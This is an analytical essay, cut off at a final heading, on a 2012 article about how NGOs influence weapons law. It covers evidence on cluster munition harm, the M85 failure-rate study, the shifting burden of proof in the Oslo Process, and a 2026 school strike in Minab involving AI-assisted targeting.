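# Brian Rappert on how civil society helps set standards for new weapons

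## The 2012 article and the problem it addresses

International humanitarian law is the set of treaties and customary rules that limit how armies fight and which weapons they may use. Governments make this law, but non-governmental organisations (NGOs) have strongly influenced some of its newer parts, above all the treaties that ban landmines and cluster munitions. In *The roles of civil society in the development of standards around new weapons*, Brian Rappert, Richard Moyes, Anna Crowe and Thomas Nash (2012) examined what such organisations do when governments set limits on weapons. The *International Review of the Red Cross* published the article in an issue on new technologies and warfare.

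The authors name five roles that civil society plays without being officially asked to. They contrast these with states' legal checks on their own new weapons, which they find narrow and mostly secret, and conclude that campaigners should start scrutinising those checks. By "civil society" they mean mainly NGOs, working together or in coalitions, that try to reduce harm by changing practice, policy or law. This narrow use of a loose term excludes some non-governmental groups, such as trade associations of arms manufacturers.

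### General rules and bans on single weapons

The law of weapons balances military necessity (what an army needs to do to defeat its enemy) against humanity (the wish to spare people suffering). Additional Protocol I (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, makes this balance more specific. Article 35 forbids weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". This protects soldiers too. An army may shoot an enemy soldier, but not with a weapon whose design makes the wound worse for no military gain. Article 51 forbids indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military target or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Its rule of proportionality also makes an attack unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage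 anticipated".

These rules apply to every weapon without naming any, whereas some treaties ban a particular weapon. Cluster munitions, for example, are shells, rockets or bombs that open and scatter smaller explosives called submunitions. Under the general rules, a commander who wants to fire one has to judge for each attack whether the likely civilian deaths are excessive, and two competent lawyers may well disagree about the answer. If the commander's state has joined a ban, the commander may not fire it at all, whatever the likely death toll. Bans of this kind are old. *International humanitarian law and policy on Weapons and disarmament*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists treaties of 1868 and 1899 against exploding projectiles and expanding bullets.

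Three modern treaties matter for the article. The 1997 Mine Ban Convention prohibits anti-personnel landmines. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which 107 states adopted that May, bans weapons that endanger civilians both during and after an attack. Borrie (2009) explains in *Unacceptable Harm* that they tend to strike indiscriminately when fired and leave unexploded submunitions behind. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a UN framework whose members decide by consensus. Its five protocols apply the rules on unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate weapons to particular kinds of arms. The ICRC points out that the general rules still bind states where no protocol covers a weapon. Governments negotiated the cluster munition ban outside the CCW in 2007 and 2008, in what became the Oslo Process, and three of the article's four authors took part in the campaign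 behind it.

### The authors and their stake

Rappert was Professor of Science, Technology and Public Affairs at the University of Exeter, where, according to his university profile, he studied "how data and information are managed in areas of public controversy". Moyes and Nash ran Article 36, a British NGO named after the rule requiring states to check new weapons. Nash had earlier coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition, the international alliance of NGOs that campaigned for the 2008 treaty. Moyes had co-chaired it and, according to his openDemocracy profile, led its work on the treaty's definitions. Crowe, a former New Zealand government lawyer, had just finished a master's degree in law at Harvard. Her connection to the subject was lighter, as she had worked on it as a student in the cluster munition team of Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic.

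Rappert was the academic of the group, but he was also close to the campaign. In his history of the ban for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), John Borrie calls him "a participant-observer of the Coalition since its origins". In 2004 and 2005 the Coalition had little money, and some of its most experienced members would not yet call for a ban. Borrie describes Moyes and Nash working out much of the campaign's later thinking in those years, with help from Rappert and others. In July 2005 Rappert circulated a discussion paper on strategy to the Coalition's members. That November Landmine Action, the NGO where Moyes then worked, published Rappert's report on British policy, *Out of Balance*, which Moyes edited.

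*Enhancing International Disarmament*, a University of Exeter case study, makes a larger claim for Rappert's influence. Exeter submitted it to Britain's national research assessment as evidence that the university's research had effects outside academia. The study credits Rappert with having "formulated and advocated an intellectual strategy" for deciding what the treaty would prohibit. It also quotes a letter from the NGOs' lead negotiator, who called Rappert's change of approach central to the campaign. The study does not name the negotiator, but its description (a former co-chair, by then a coordinator) fits Moyes. If it was Moyes, the most favorable testimony about Rappert's influence came from a regular co-author. Borrie's account claims less and is probably more reliable, although he also had a connection to Rappert, who had consulted him for the 2005 strategy paper.

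The authors were therefore partly assessing their own work. The biographical notes at the head of the article mention Nash's post at the Coalition but omit Moyes's post there and Rappert's long involvement. The authors also rely partly on their own evidence, citing *Out of Balance* to show that Britain had gathered no data on the humanitarian impact of cluster munitions. Their conclusion was already a campaign aim. In a blog post of May 2012, Moyes and Nash (2012) urged civil society to press for an international ban on fully autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision) and for "a better framework for reviewing new weapons".

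None of this makes the argument wrong, and insiders know things about a campaign that outsiders would struggle to find out. Rappert and his co-authors criticise their own side at some length, for instance over how shaky an NGO's mandate to speak for victims can be. But the article is not an independent audit of what NGOs achieved.

### From disputed rules to scrutiny of reviews

Rappert and colleagues start from the premise that general rules do not settle whether a weapon is acceptable. They note that officials and legal scholars read the phrases about civilian loss and military advantage in significantly different ways. The ban on unnecessary suffering is no easier to apply. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guides to the law of war, considers the ban's meaning unclear despite the ICRC's attempts to set objective criteria.

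Nuclear weapons are the starkest example. In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits their threat or use. With only general rules to apply, the court said in 1996 that such use would generally be unlawful, but it could not say whether this held for a state whose survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided the matter.

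The article's second premise is that when the rules do not settle the matter, states leave the decision to "a tight coterie of government, military, and commercial officials". This protects secrets but limits what the deciders know and whose worries they hear. It also gives the decision to people with reasons to favour the weapon, because careers, budgets and strategies form around a technology once development begins. Researchers in technology policy have long recommended ways of staying flexible, such as limiting use at first and testing concerns early, but the pursuit of military advantage and commercial gain works against all of them. The people most at risk also usually live in another country. Moyes and Nash draw a contrast with medicines, where a government approving a drug worries about inadvertent harm to its own citizens. With weapons, it generally expects the victims to be "elsewhere".

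NGOs have moved into this gap. The authors call their part in it informal because no official body generally mandates it, and they divide it into five overlapping roles:

- information gathering: collecting data on what weapons do to people, and demanding the data that states hold;
- analysing: judging how serious the harm is, whether the weapon causes it, and what to do about it;
- framing: setting out what is wrong with a particular weapon, why, and who should act;
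- redefining: changing the general way in which people judge weapons, beyond the case of one weapon;
- communicating and representing: taking the case to officials, parliaments and the press, and speaking for the people affected.

NGO involvement has been uneven across weapons. The Cluster Munition Coalition had around 400 member organisations in some 100 countries, and a similarly broad alliance worked against landmines. NGOs were much less involved in the work on blinding lasers, which they pursued mostly through expert discussion in established forums. They had campaigned widely against nuclear weapons but by 2012 had not secured a treaty prohibiting them. Money is short in every area, with far more spent on developing weapons than on documenting the harm they cause. In the view of Rappert and his co-authors, the fact that NGOs had to do this work raises doubts about how well states carry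 out their own duties, so they do not treat it as a success story for civil society.

States have a procedure that might fill the gap. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges them to determine whether the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". Rappert and his co-authors argue that these weapon reviews, as states practise them, are too narrow, too secret and too few to fill it. They therefore conclude that NGOs should scrutinise the reviews as well as campaign against particular weapons.

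The conclusion does not follow from the premises alone. Even if reviews are as poor as the authors believe, outside scrutiny might not improve them, particularly when a government can decline to publish anything. The authors give no case in which NGO pressure changed the outcome of a review. The conclusion is also in tension with the argument's starting point. If general rules leave the acceptability of weapons in dispute, even an excellent legal review will approve some weapons that many people find intolerable. The authors acknowledge that existing law may reasonably allow a technology "despite concerns about its humanitarian or environmental impact". They answer that democratic states owe a moral justification for new weapons as well as a legal one. This goes well beyond what Article 36 requires, so the scrutiny they have in mind would have to push reviewers past their legal brief as well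 as hold them to it.

### Legitimising other weapons, and diverting attention

Rappert and his co-authors warn that a ban may legitimise the weapons it leaves alone. Calling some ways of killing illegitimate implies that others are legitimate, so a campaign against cluster bombs could make an ordinary large bomb look respectable by comparison, or even suggest tacit acceptance of the war in which it is used. They say that such risks "cannot be easily dismissed", and that they also apply to new technologies. Alarm about robots or directed energy weapons might make existing means of warfare seem more normal, even though those urgently need controls of their own.

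Critics of weapons bans have pressed this point much harder, arguing that new legal regimes of this sort legitimate war and American dominance. Margarita Petrova, a political scientist, replies to them in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique* (2018), a study of the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. She argues that the NGOs used principles armed forces already professed to attack what those forces did, and that the resulting treaties restrained US policy and undermined its legitimacy. If she is right, the bans did not simply serve the strongest military power. Her argument does less to answer the worry about other weapons, because a government can accept limits on cluster munitions while its use of ordinary bombs goes unquestioned. Petrova also accepts that the campaigns did not fundamentally challenge the laws of war.

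The other warning is that new technologies excite journalists and the public, and may draw effort and money away from weapons that are already causing severe harm. Moyes and Nash faced this dilemma themselves. In their blog post, they quoted a count by the NGO Action on Armed Violence of 21,499 civilians reported killed or injured by explosive weapons in 2011, across 68 countries and territories. In the same post, they asked civil society to organise against fully autonomous weapons, while admitting that these might sound like science fiction. Moyes was also a coordinator of the International Network on Explosive Weapons, which campaigned against the bombing and shelling of towns.

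Rappert and his co-authors offer a practical answer to the problem of attention. An NGO that cannot afford a separate campaign on every emerging technology can examine the review procedure that all of them are supposed to pass through, which "may provide an efficient entry point". This would save money and time, since treaty campaigns are expensive and take years. But the Article 36 duty concerns *new* weapons, so an NGO that moved its staff onto weapon reviews could divert attention from weapons already in use, as the authors fear. The approach works only if states also reopen their reviews of weapons in service when evidence of harm emerges. The authors want this, but say states have hardly ever done it. They offer no comparable remedy for the danger of legitimising other weapons, and ask campaigners to try to avoid it without explaining how.

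## Evidence of harm and speaking for those harmed

An NGO gathers information when it counts the people killed in a bombed town. It analyzes that information when it concludes, for example, that cluster munitions caused most of the deaths and that a better fuze would not have prevented them. It communicates when it tells a minister about these findings, and it goes further, to representing, when it claims to speak for the people the weapon hurts. An NGO can do one of these well and another badly, for instance by counting the deaths accurately but blaming the wrong weapon. Even a sound analysis doesn't give it the authority to say what the victims want.

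### Counting the dead

Rappert and colleagues ask what any data on harm cover, how far one can trust them, and when they become available. The Iraq War that began in 2003 illustrates the problem of coverage. Neither the United States nor Britain tried to produce figures for civilian deaths, so NGOs took on the work. One, Iraq Body Count, worked systematically through media reports and published a list of civilian deaths, which researchers could later break down by perpetrator and type of weapon.

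The list covers only direct deaths, those caused by the violence itself. It leaves out a child who dies of dysentery after bombing has cut off clean water. A 2008 report on the global burden of armed violence, which the article cites, found that such indirect deaths substantially outnumbered direct ones. Two honest researchers can therefore publish very different totals for the same war. The authors think much of the public dispute over Iraqi deaths arose because people made different assumptions about what to measure, or misunderstood what others had measured. Direct deaths are easier to tie to a particular weapon, but counting only those makes a weapon that mainly destroys power stations look safer than it is.

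Campaigners can also get their numbers wrong. One once-prominent claim was that there were "110 million mines in the ground". Rappert and his co-authors cite a 2006 chapter by Christian Ruge, who recounted how people had extrapolated from limited data and then treated the result as fact. An inflated figure may win attention, but it gives governments a reason to doubt the next one. Handicap International, an aid organisation, was more careful in its 2007 survey of cluster munition casualties. According to Borrie's history for UNIDIR, it gave 13,306 recorded and confirmed casualties, and separately an estimate of at least 55,000 and perhaps as many as 100,000. Readers who distrust the estimate still have the confirmed cases. Governments have often attacked NGOs' methods while offering no data of their own.

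The evidence against landmines and cluster munitions had an effect only after armies had used both weapons widely and harmed many civilians.

### What British ministers knew

In *Out of Balance*, Rappert (2005) checked British ministers' years-long claim that their use of cluster munitions struck the right balance between military need and the danger to civilians. If ministers had weighed the two, they should have had some evidence about the danger to civilians. Rappert searched Hansard, the nearly verbatim record of Parliament, for every mention of cluster bombs, munitions or weapons since January 1990. He found more than 900 entries, sorted them for duplicates and substance, and then examined them for common themes.

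British ministers had very little evidence of the harm cluster munitions did to civilians. In April 2003 Geoff Hoon, the defence secretary, told the Commons that he was "confident that the right balance has been struck". Three months later the MP Joan Ruddock asked what reviews the Ministry of Defence had made of civilian casualties from unexploded submunitions in the Gulf, Kosovo and Afghanistan. Adam Ingram, the armed forces minister, answered that it had made none. Officials also treated figures from outside government with suspicion. That summer they said they had received no proven reports of civilian casualties from cluster munitions in Iraq, while Iraq Body Count estimated that American and British cluster munitions had killed at least 200 civilians there, and possibly 372.

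The ministry said that about 5% of the bomblets in its BL755 cluster bomb failed to explode. Rappert found that information on failure rates came largely from manufacturers' tests, and that the government's own numbers from the 1982 Falklands War contradicted the 5% figure. Britain had dropped 106 or 107 of the bombs there, each holding 147 bomblets, for a total of at most 15,729. Clearance teams later removed 1,492 unexploded bomblets, or 9.5% of that total, and the true failure rate may be higher because the teams may have missed some. The minister who supplied these numbers in May 2000 had told Parliament in February that trials and field data showed a rate of about 5%.

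Hansard contains only what ministers chose to tell Parliament, so Rappert's method could not detect a secret study. But such a study would be hard to reconcile with Ingram's flat answer. Rappert's finding about the battlefield is weaker. He found no substantive public evidence of how officers estimated civilian harm before particular strikes, but they may have made careful estimates without publishing them. *The Independent* put the report on its front page. According to Borrie, the report met with silence at the CCW, and the British delegation avoided the subject.

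The rule of proportionality counts only the harm that an attacker can expect, and lawyers disagreed about whether this included civilian deaths from submunitions months after an attack. The British barrister Christopher Greenwood held that such deaths depended on too many unknowns to be assessed at the time of the attack. The ICRC replied that experience had by then made them foreseeable. A government that never studies the aftermath of its own attacks will find it easier to side with Greenwood. In 2005, Rappert noted the perverse possibility that officials might treat their own failure to investigate as evidence that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

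By 2012 Rappert and colleagues were making a sharper charge, writing of "active efforts to remain ignorant" about civilian deaths in Iraq. They cite Rappert's own article, *States of ignorance*, on the unmaking and remaking of death tolls. *Out of Balance* does not support so strong a charge by itself, because most of its evidence is consistent with either neglect or intent. The most suggestive detail is from southern Iraq, where teams had cleared about 5,800 submunitions in the British-led sector by May 2004. Ingram said that the figures did not separate them by type or country of origin. But a 2005 British Army letter described reporting rules that required teams to identify explosives by their specific nature where possible, so the ministry could apparently have had such data if it had wanted them. That suggests a lack of interest, though perhaps not a policy of ignorance. A group of NGOs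 has tried to stop states from using ignorance as an excuse by calling on them to accept a responsibility to record, identify and acknowledge every casualty of armed violence.

Secrecy leaves outsiders with the same gap even when a government has the figures. In 2011 CCW members were discussing a protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. Human Rights Watch, which opposed the draft, complained that the major users and producers refused to reveal how many of their weapons the ban would cover.

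### A failure rate that decided an argument

One set of measurements changed the course of the Oslo Process negotiations. Several governments wanted to keep submunitions that self-destruct if they fail to explode on impact, arguing that hardly any would then remain dangerous. Their best example was the M85, an Israeli submunition with a claimed failure rate of 1%.

Grethe Østern of Norwegian People's Aid, an NGO that clears explosives, set out to check this with Ove Dullum of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and Colin King, an independent bomb disposal expert. Israel had fired M85s into southern Lebanon in 2006, and the UN's mine action centre there agreed to assign Norwegian People's Aid some sites that it knew contained unexploded ones. The researchers combined evidence from these sites with results from Norwegian government tests and, Borrie reports, found that about 10% of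 M85s failed in combat. Moyes helped edit the study, which the 2012 article presents as a good example of useful analysis.

Suppose an army fires 4 million submunitions in a bombardment. A 1% failure rate would leave 40,000 unexploded, and a 10% rate would leave 400,000. This is an illustration, not an estimate for Lebanon, where not all the submunitions were M85s.

The sites were not a random sample. Picking places that already had duds could push the measured rate up, while any duds the teams missed would push it down. Still, only a very skewed choice of sites could turn a true rate of 1% into a measured rate of 10%.

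The researchers presented their findings to governments at a conference in Vienna in December 2007, and Borrie thinks that perhaps no other study had as much immediate impact on the negotiations. The ICRC helped by telling the same conference that its phrase "inaccurate and unreliable" described what was wrong with the vast majority of existing cluster munitions and was not a test for exempting the rest. Some governments had been citing the phrase as though it meant that accurate and reliable cluster munitions were acceptable. Slovakia, Switzerland and Britain still defended self-destructing submunitions at the next conference, but most participants no longer found the argument tenable, and the proposal for a general exemption failed.

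### Why data cannot settle what is acceptable

The M85 study had this effect because the weapon's defenders had already said what failure rate would justify its use. The study showed that the M85 did not meet that standard, which many governments had adopted as policy. Without an agreed standard, a failure rate cannot settle whether a weapon is acceptable. In 2001 Ingram told Parliament that the RBL755, an updated BL755, had performed reliably in Kosovo. In 2005 Britain told the CCW that the same weapon's failure rate was "unacceptably high", but still planned to keep it for several more years. Rappert could find no explanation of what had changed.

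The ICRC ran into this difficulty with its SIrUS project, named after the legal phrase "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". In 1997 the project tried to use data on the injuries weapons cause to determine which weapons the law bans on those grounds. Military lawyers objected. Rappert and colleagues cite Major Donna Marie Verchio, who called the project "well-intentioned, but unnecessary and superfluous" in the *Air Force Law Review* in 2001. They think the project arguably relied too much on data to make decisions.

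Medical evidence can measure the harm a weapon causes, but it cannot on its own establish whether that harm is "unnecessary". Suppose surgeons find that a new bullet kills 30% of the soldiers it hits and an older one 20%. Whether the extra deaths are unnecessary depends on what the new bullet allows an army to do and how much suffering that is worth. Claims of military need are open to the same objection. During the Kosovo war the British foreign secretary defended the RBL755 as an anti-tank weapon, but the Ministry of Defence's own analysis later found it effective only against soft-skinned vehicles. Even a correct account of what it could destroy would not have established how many civilian deaths that was worth.

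People also decide which harms to study before they have any data. Rappert and his co-authors observe that officials and NGOs rarely see a problem in weapons that blast pieces of flesh off their victims, because such wounds are common in war. Injuries from an unusual weapon, such as white phosphorus, may attract far more attention even where ordinary explosives kill and injure many more civilians.

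### A weapon with no record, and the Minab strike

If no army has used a weapon, there are no casualties to count, so critics have to ask for technical information, such as how the weapon finds its target and how often it fails in tests. Landmine Action, Austcare and Handicap International did this for sensor-fuzed weapons, which carry submunitions designed to detect and attack individual vehicles. But ministries and manufacturers hold most of this information, and test results can mislead. The M85, for example, did much better in tests than in Lebanon. A government that insists on proof of harm will get it only after people have been harmed, while one that acts without proof may end up relying on another figure like the 110 million mines. The article recognises that new weapons need other kinds of evidence but doesn't say how much is enough.

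The strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, suggests that when the new technology is software, the dispute may not become easier once armies use it. The strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The US military was using Maven, a system from Palantir. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, Maven analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. Officers review the targets, so Maven is not an autonomous weapon, but a former US official told O'Connor that they have very little time for this review.

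The main dispute about the Minab school strike is its cause, though counts of the children killed also differ slightly. O'Connor notes that press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) singles out the software in its headline, but its summary of the unreleased Pentagon review also lists old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, traces the basic problem to a military record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. By late November the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

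These accounts are partly compatible. If the record was wrong, the software may have worked as its designers intended and passed the error on faster than anyone could check it. That could be called a failure of AI, of record-keeping or of command. To decide which, an outsider would need to know what the system displayed, what warnings the officers received and who approved the target. The Pentagon and Palantir are best placed to know this. Targeting software leaves nothing in the rubble like the unexploded M85s that deminers can pick up and count. NGOs can still count the dead, but it is much harder for them to say what part the technology played.

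Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". Rappert makes a similar complaint about Britain, which never made its reviews. The Pentagon did investigate, but as long as it withholds the results, the public can learn little more than if it had not. The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary points out that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, submit to an independent audit and account publicly for its actions after grave harm to civilians.

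### Who may speak for the victims

The families in Minab have no vote in the country whose officials adopted Maven. Most people at risk from a weapon are in the same position, and states seldom include them in discussions about whether the weapon is acceptable. The victims' own government may speak for them, but it has its own interests. When Iran's ambassador addressed the UN Security Council in November and condemned the use of AI in the war, he was also making his government's case against an enemy.

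NGOs try to fill the gap, but they are unelected too. Rappert and colleagues admit that the basis for NGOs' mandate is "often unclear", and that campaigns may use victims as figureheads without giving them authority over how others present them. Handicap International tried to avoid this in 2007 by helping survivors, whom it called Ban Advocates, to argue for a ban themselves. Several of them spoke to governments at a conference in Belgrade that October, including Slađan Vučković, a Serbian deminer injured by an American submunition. Borrie writes that the Coalition's leadership was otherwise mostly able-bodied, white and Western. Some of the Coalition's members feared that the project would look exploitative, and the organisers took care to involve the survivors in decisions about their roles. In the CCW, the few survivors who came sat at the back with the NGOs and occasionally spoke at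 the end of a session.

This gives an NGO a much better claim to speak for victims than writing about them from Geneva would. But survivors who join a campaign for a ban are not a cross-section of everyone the weapon has harmed, and some of the others may care more about medical treatment or getting their fields cleared than about a ban. Campaigners also have to fit very different experiences into a single case. In the 1970s, critics of cluster munitions concentrated on what the weapons did to soldiers, while the Oslo Process focused largely on civilians.

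How much of a mandate an NGO needs probably depends on what it claims. Norwegian People's Aid needed skill and honesty to report the M85's failure rate, but not anyone's permission, since the rate would be the same whoever counted the duds. If it had said that Lebanese villagers wanted a ban more than new wells, it would have needed to ask them. With a weapon that no army has used, there is nobody to ask yet, and an NGO that opposes it speaks for people who do not know they are at risk.

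## Framing a weapon and shifting the burden of proof

When no army has used a weapon, its critics have to rely on framing, which means arguing about what is wrong with the weapon and who should act. Rappert and colleagues count the choice of forum as part of framing, because governments can agree that a problem exists without addressing it in any forum. Redefining applies to more than a single weapon. An NGO that objects to unexploded submunitions in farmers' fields is framing cluster munitions. If it demands that governments justify any weapon before using it near civilians, it is redefining, because the demand would also apply to weapons not yet invented.

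NGOs have tried several redefinitions. They promoted "human security", which puts the safety of people ahead of the security of states. Others have treated violence as a preventable health problem, which gives doctors a say alongside officers and lawyers, or proposed assessing some weapons the way regulators assess medicines.

### Five grounds for objecting to a weapon

The article lists five grounds on which people have called for controls:

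- The way the weapon works makes it likely to hit the wrong people. Biological weapons are an example.
- The weapon has a record of hitting the wrong people, as anti-personnel mines do.
- It injures even enemy soldiers in an unacceptable way. Blinding lasers and expanding "dum-dum" bullets are examples.
- It does lasting damage to the environment, infrastructure or the economy, as unexploded munitions do when they keep farmers off their land.
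- It ends up in the wrong hands, a common complaint about small arms.

Critics of a weapon with no record can still raise all of these objections except the one about its record. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before the weapons were in general use. Some people had defended them by arguing that blinding a soldier is better than killing one. Supporters of the ban answered that the injury was permanent, that no prosthesis could restore sight, and that people feared blindness more than almost any other wound. They could make this case without casualty figures because people already knew what blindness was.

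Campaigners who agree on the harm a weapon causes may still disagree about the law, even within the same coalition. Some argue that the weapon already breaks existing rules, and others that states need a new one. Campaigners also have to say how far the harm comes from the weapon itself rather than from how it is used. There is a stronger case for a ban if the weapon harms civilians whenever it is fired, whereas a rule on its use in towns may be enough if it harms them only there.

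### From soldiers' wounds to civilian deaths

Critics of cluster munitions changed their main objection over three decades. In 1974 Sweden and six other states proposed a ban on cluster warheads whose bomblets throw out large numbers of small fragments or pellets. They were reacting to the war in Indochina, where the United States used weapons such as the CBU-24. According to Borrie's history for UNIDIR, one of these bombs could spread up to 200,000 steel balls. The seven states argued that many small wounds caused more pain than a single wound, made surgery harder and raised the risk of death.

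By 2008, Rappert and his co-authors write, this problem "barely featured" in the case for a ban. They slightly overstate the contrast, because the 1974 proposal also objected that the weapons struck indiscriminately over large areas. Diplomats at the time largely overlooked the danger from submunitions that failed to explode, although there was already evidence of it. When German aircraft dropped about 1,000 small bombs on the English port of Grimsby in 1943, most of the deaths came after the raid ended. In 1973 Earl Martin, an American who had worked with refugees in Indochina, warned in the *Washington Post* that Vietnamese farmers would be finding such bombs for generations.

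The United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, an overview of the treaty and its legal background, helps explain a weakness in the objection about wounds. Cluster munitions injure soldiers in much the same way as other weapons that scatter fragments, so condemning the wounds meant condemning a large share of ordinary shells and bombs. The United States and several European governments attacked the proposal, and by 1976 Sweden itself seemed to have lost interest. In 1980 states agreed only to ban weapons that injure mainly by fragments X-rays cannot detect. The ban did not cover even the American submunition that had prompted this concern, because its plastic parts were not the main cause of injury.

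The change of framing also widened the ban campaigners could ask for. The 1974 proposal concerned fragmentation weapons suited to use against people, and would have largely exempted submunitions designed to pierce tanks. But unexploded anti-tank submunitions can also kill civilians, so an argument based on civilian deaths applied to both kinds.

### What the authors expected critics to say about new weapons

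In 2012 Rappert and his co-authors suggested how critics might frame three emerging technologies. Cyber attacks on public infrastructure could harm the wrong people and cause unforeseeable damage, and the means to carry them out could spread to the wrong hands. Directed energy weapons, such as microwave beams, could injure people in the wrong way. Victims would not see the beam and might not understand what was happening to them, and nobody knew the long-term effects.

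Autonomous weapons could attack the wrong people because a sensor and an algorithm would decide when to strike. The authors added that nobody might be properly accountable for such an attack, and that it might violate the assumption that humans control decisions to kill. The last two objections do not fit the five grounds, which concern a weapon's effects and the people who get hold of it. Both would still apply to a machine that hit only enemy soldiers and killed them no more painfully than a rifle does. The authors expected new kinds of objection. They noted that drones had raised questions about accountability, and that future disputes might concern the attacks a technology makes easy more than the technology itself.

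### How the Oslo Process reversed the burden of proof

Rappert and Moyes think the Oslo Process did more than reframe one weapon. They argued this in a 2009 article in the *Nonproliferation Review* and developed the argument in a 2010 article on precaution.

They begin with the usual approach, in which commanders judge each attack separately and the weapon remains lawful until its critics prove that the harm is excessive. Critics who want to ban a whole class of weapon have to show that the harm would outweigh the military advantage in all the situations in which armies might use it. This is very hard because cluster munitions and battles vary, and any gap in the evidence helps keep the weapon lawful.

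In 2006 and 2007 several NGOs and international organisations proposed the opposite presumption for cluster munitions. They argued that the weapons had done so much harm over so many decades that states should treat the whole category as unacceptable. A government that wanted to keep a particular type would then have to show why that type deserved an exception.

The negotiators built this presumption into the draft treaty. At Oslo in February 2007, 46 states had promised to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", and some of them took this to mean only the worst types. The draft for the Vienna conference that December dropped the phrase and defined a cluster munition as any munition designed to release explosive submunitions. A list of exceptions followed, marked (a), (b) and (c), with only dots after each letter. A government that wanted to keep a weapon had to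 persuade the others to fill in one of the blanks. The M85 study made this much harder to do for submunitions that self-destruct.

Moyes was describing a precedent he had helped to set. Before Vienna, he and Nash lobbied the governments steering the process to keep the broad definition. Nash told them in an email that states seeking exceptions would then be "required to provide a higher level of evidence to justify their claims". But Borrie also concludes that the burden of proof moved, and he adds a more mundane reason. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who ran the talks on the definition, found it easier to organise them around what was "out" and what was "in". Rappert and his co-authors concede that many participants may not have recognised the significance of the change. This weakens the precedent, since people are less likely to repeat a method they did not notice using.

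### The five conditions in Article 2(2)(c)

The treaty that states adopted in May 2008 leaves out munitions that release only flares or smoke, for example. Article 2(2)(c) also excludes a munition with explosive submunitions if, to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks from unexploded submunitions, it meets all five of these conditions:

1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
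2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object, such as a tank.
4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, so that it goes dead if it does not explode.

Suppose an army owns a shell that holds 60 submunitions. The manufacturer says that 1% failed in trials, but nobody knows how many would fail in a war. Under the usual approach, the army may keep the shell and fire it wherever a commander judges the expected harm acceptable, because critics have no data to prove otherwise. Under the Vienna draft, the same lack of data counts against the army, because the shell is a cluster munition and the army has no evidence to justify an exception.

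The finished treaty also bans this shell, but because it holds 60 submunitions and an exempt weapon can hold at most nine. None of the conditions involves a failure rate, so the shell would be illegal even if every submunition worked. If the army replaced it with a shell holding two five-kilogram submunitions, which seek out single vehicles and have both electronic features, the new shell would be exempt, although its reliability in war would be just as uncertain.

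During the negotiations the burden of proof lay on the weapon's defenders, but the treaty uses a checklist of five conditions. In 2010 Rappert and Moyes tried to keep the burden on the defenders. They proposed that states treat the five conditions as necessary but not always sufficient, rule out borderline weapons until someone produces reasonable evidence in their favour, and review permitted weapons after any use in combat. The wording of Article 2(2)(c) gives them some support, since it names the harms that the conditions are meant to avoid. But a government whose shell meets all five can reasonably reply that these are the conditions states agreed on.

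### Objections to the argument

In *Correspondence*, a set of letters in the *Nonproliferation Review*, Elvira Rosert (2009) accepted that the burden of proof had shifted in the Oslo Process but denied that this was special. She wrote that campaigners against landmines had also shifted the burden, and had disputed the claim that mines were militarily useful. Rappert and Moyes replied that nobody had used the shift so explicitly or formally in the landmine talks, where negotiators still had to weigh military usefulness against humanitarian concerns. Their reply narrows the claim of novelty to building the presumption into the structure of a definition.

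A rule can put the burden of proof on a weapon's defenders without requiring proof that the weapon will never harm a civilian. No weapon could pass that test, since any explosive can fail to go off. Critics of precautionary rules in other fields make a similar objection, that nobody can prove a negative. Rappert and Moyes describe versions of the rule that require only reasonable grounds for expecting comparatively little harm. The 1% failure rate that the M85's defenders cited was a standard of this kind.

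The thresholds in Article 2(2)(c) are open to a different complaint because no study showed that nine submunitions are safe and ten are not. Rappert and Moyes acknowledge that negotiators chose ten submunitions and four kilograms as practical limits, with current and near-term technology in mind. Rosert suspected that states first decided which weapons to keep and then declared that these were not cluster munitions. If so, she argued, praising the treaty for banning the whole category is circular.

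Rappert and Moyes answered that facts alone don't settle any definition, and that the exclusions did serve some states' interests. But those states were also giving up large stockpiles, and as far as Rappert and Moyes knew, the treaty banned every cluster munition documented as causing civilian casualties. This is a good defence of the bargain, but it is awkward for advocates of precaution, because a weapon too new to have hurt anyone would pass the test, and precautionary rules matter most for new weapons. Slađan Vučković, a Serbian deminer who lost both arms to a submunition, disliked the exclusions and had wanted a total ban, but he told Borrie that the definition was "maybe the best that we could get".

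Precaution can also be used to argue for force. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government used similar reasoning to defend pre-emptive force, arguing that the threat was uncertain but potentially terrible, so waiting for proof was too dangerous. Rappert and Moyes knew of this parallel. They used precaution to ask who must produce evidence and what should happen when there is none, not as a rule that settles what to do. That is sensible, but it leaves governments free to decide which dangers deserve precaution, and a defence ministry may fear an invasion more than it fears unexploded submunitions.

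### States that left the treaties

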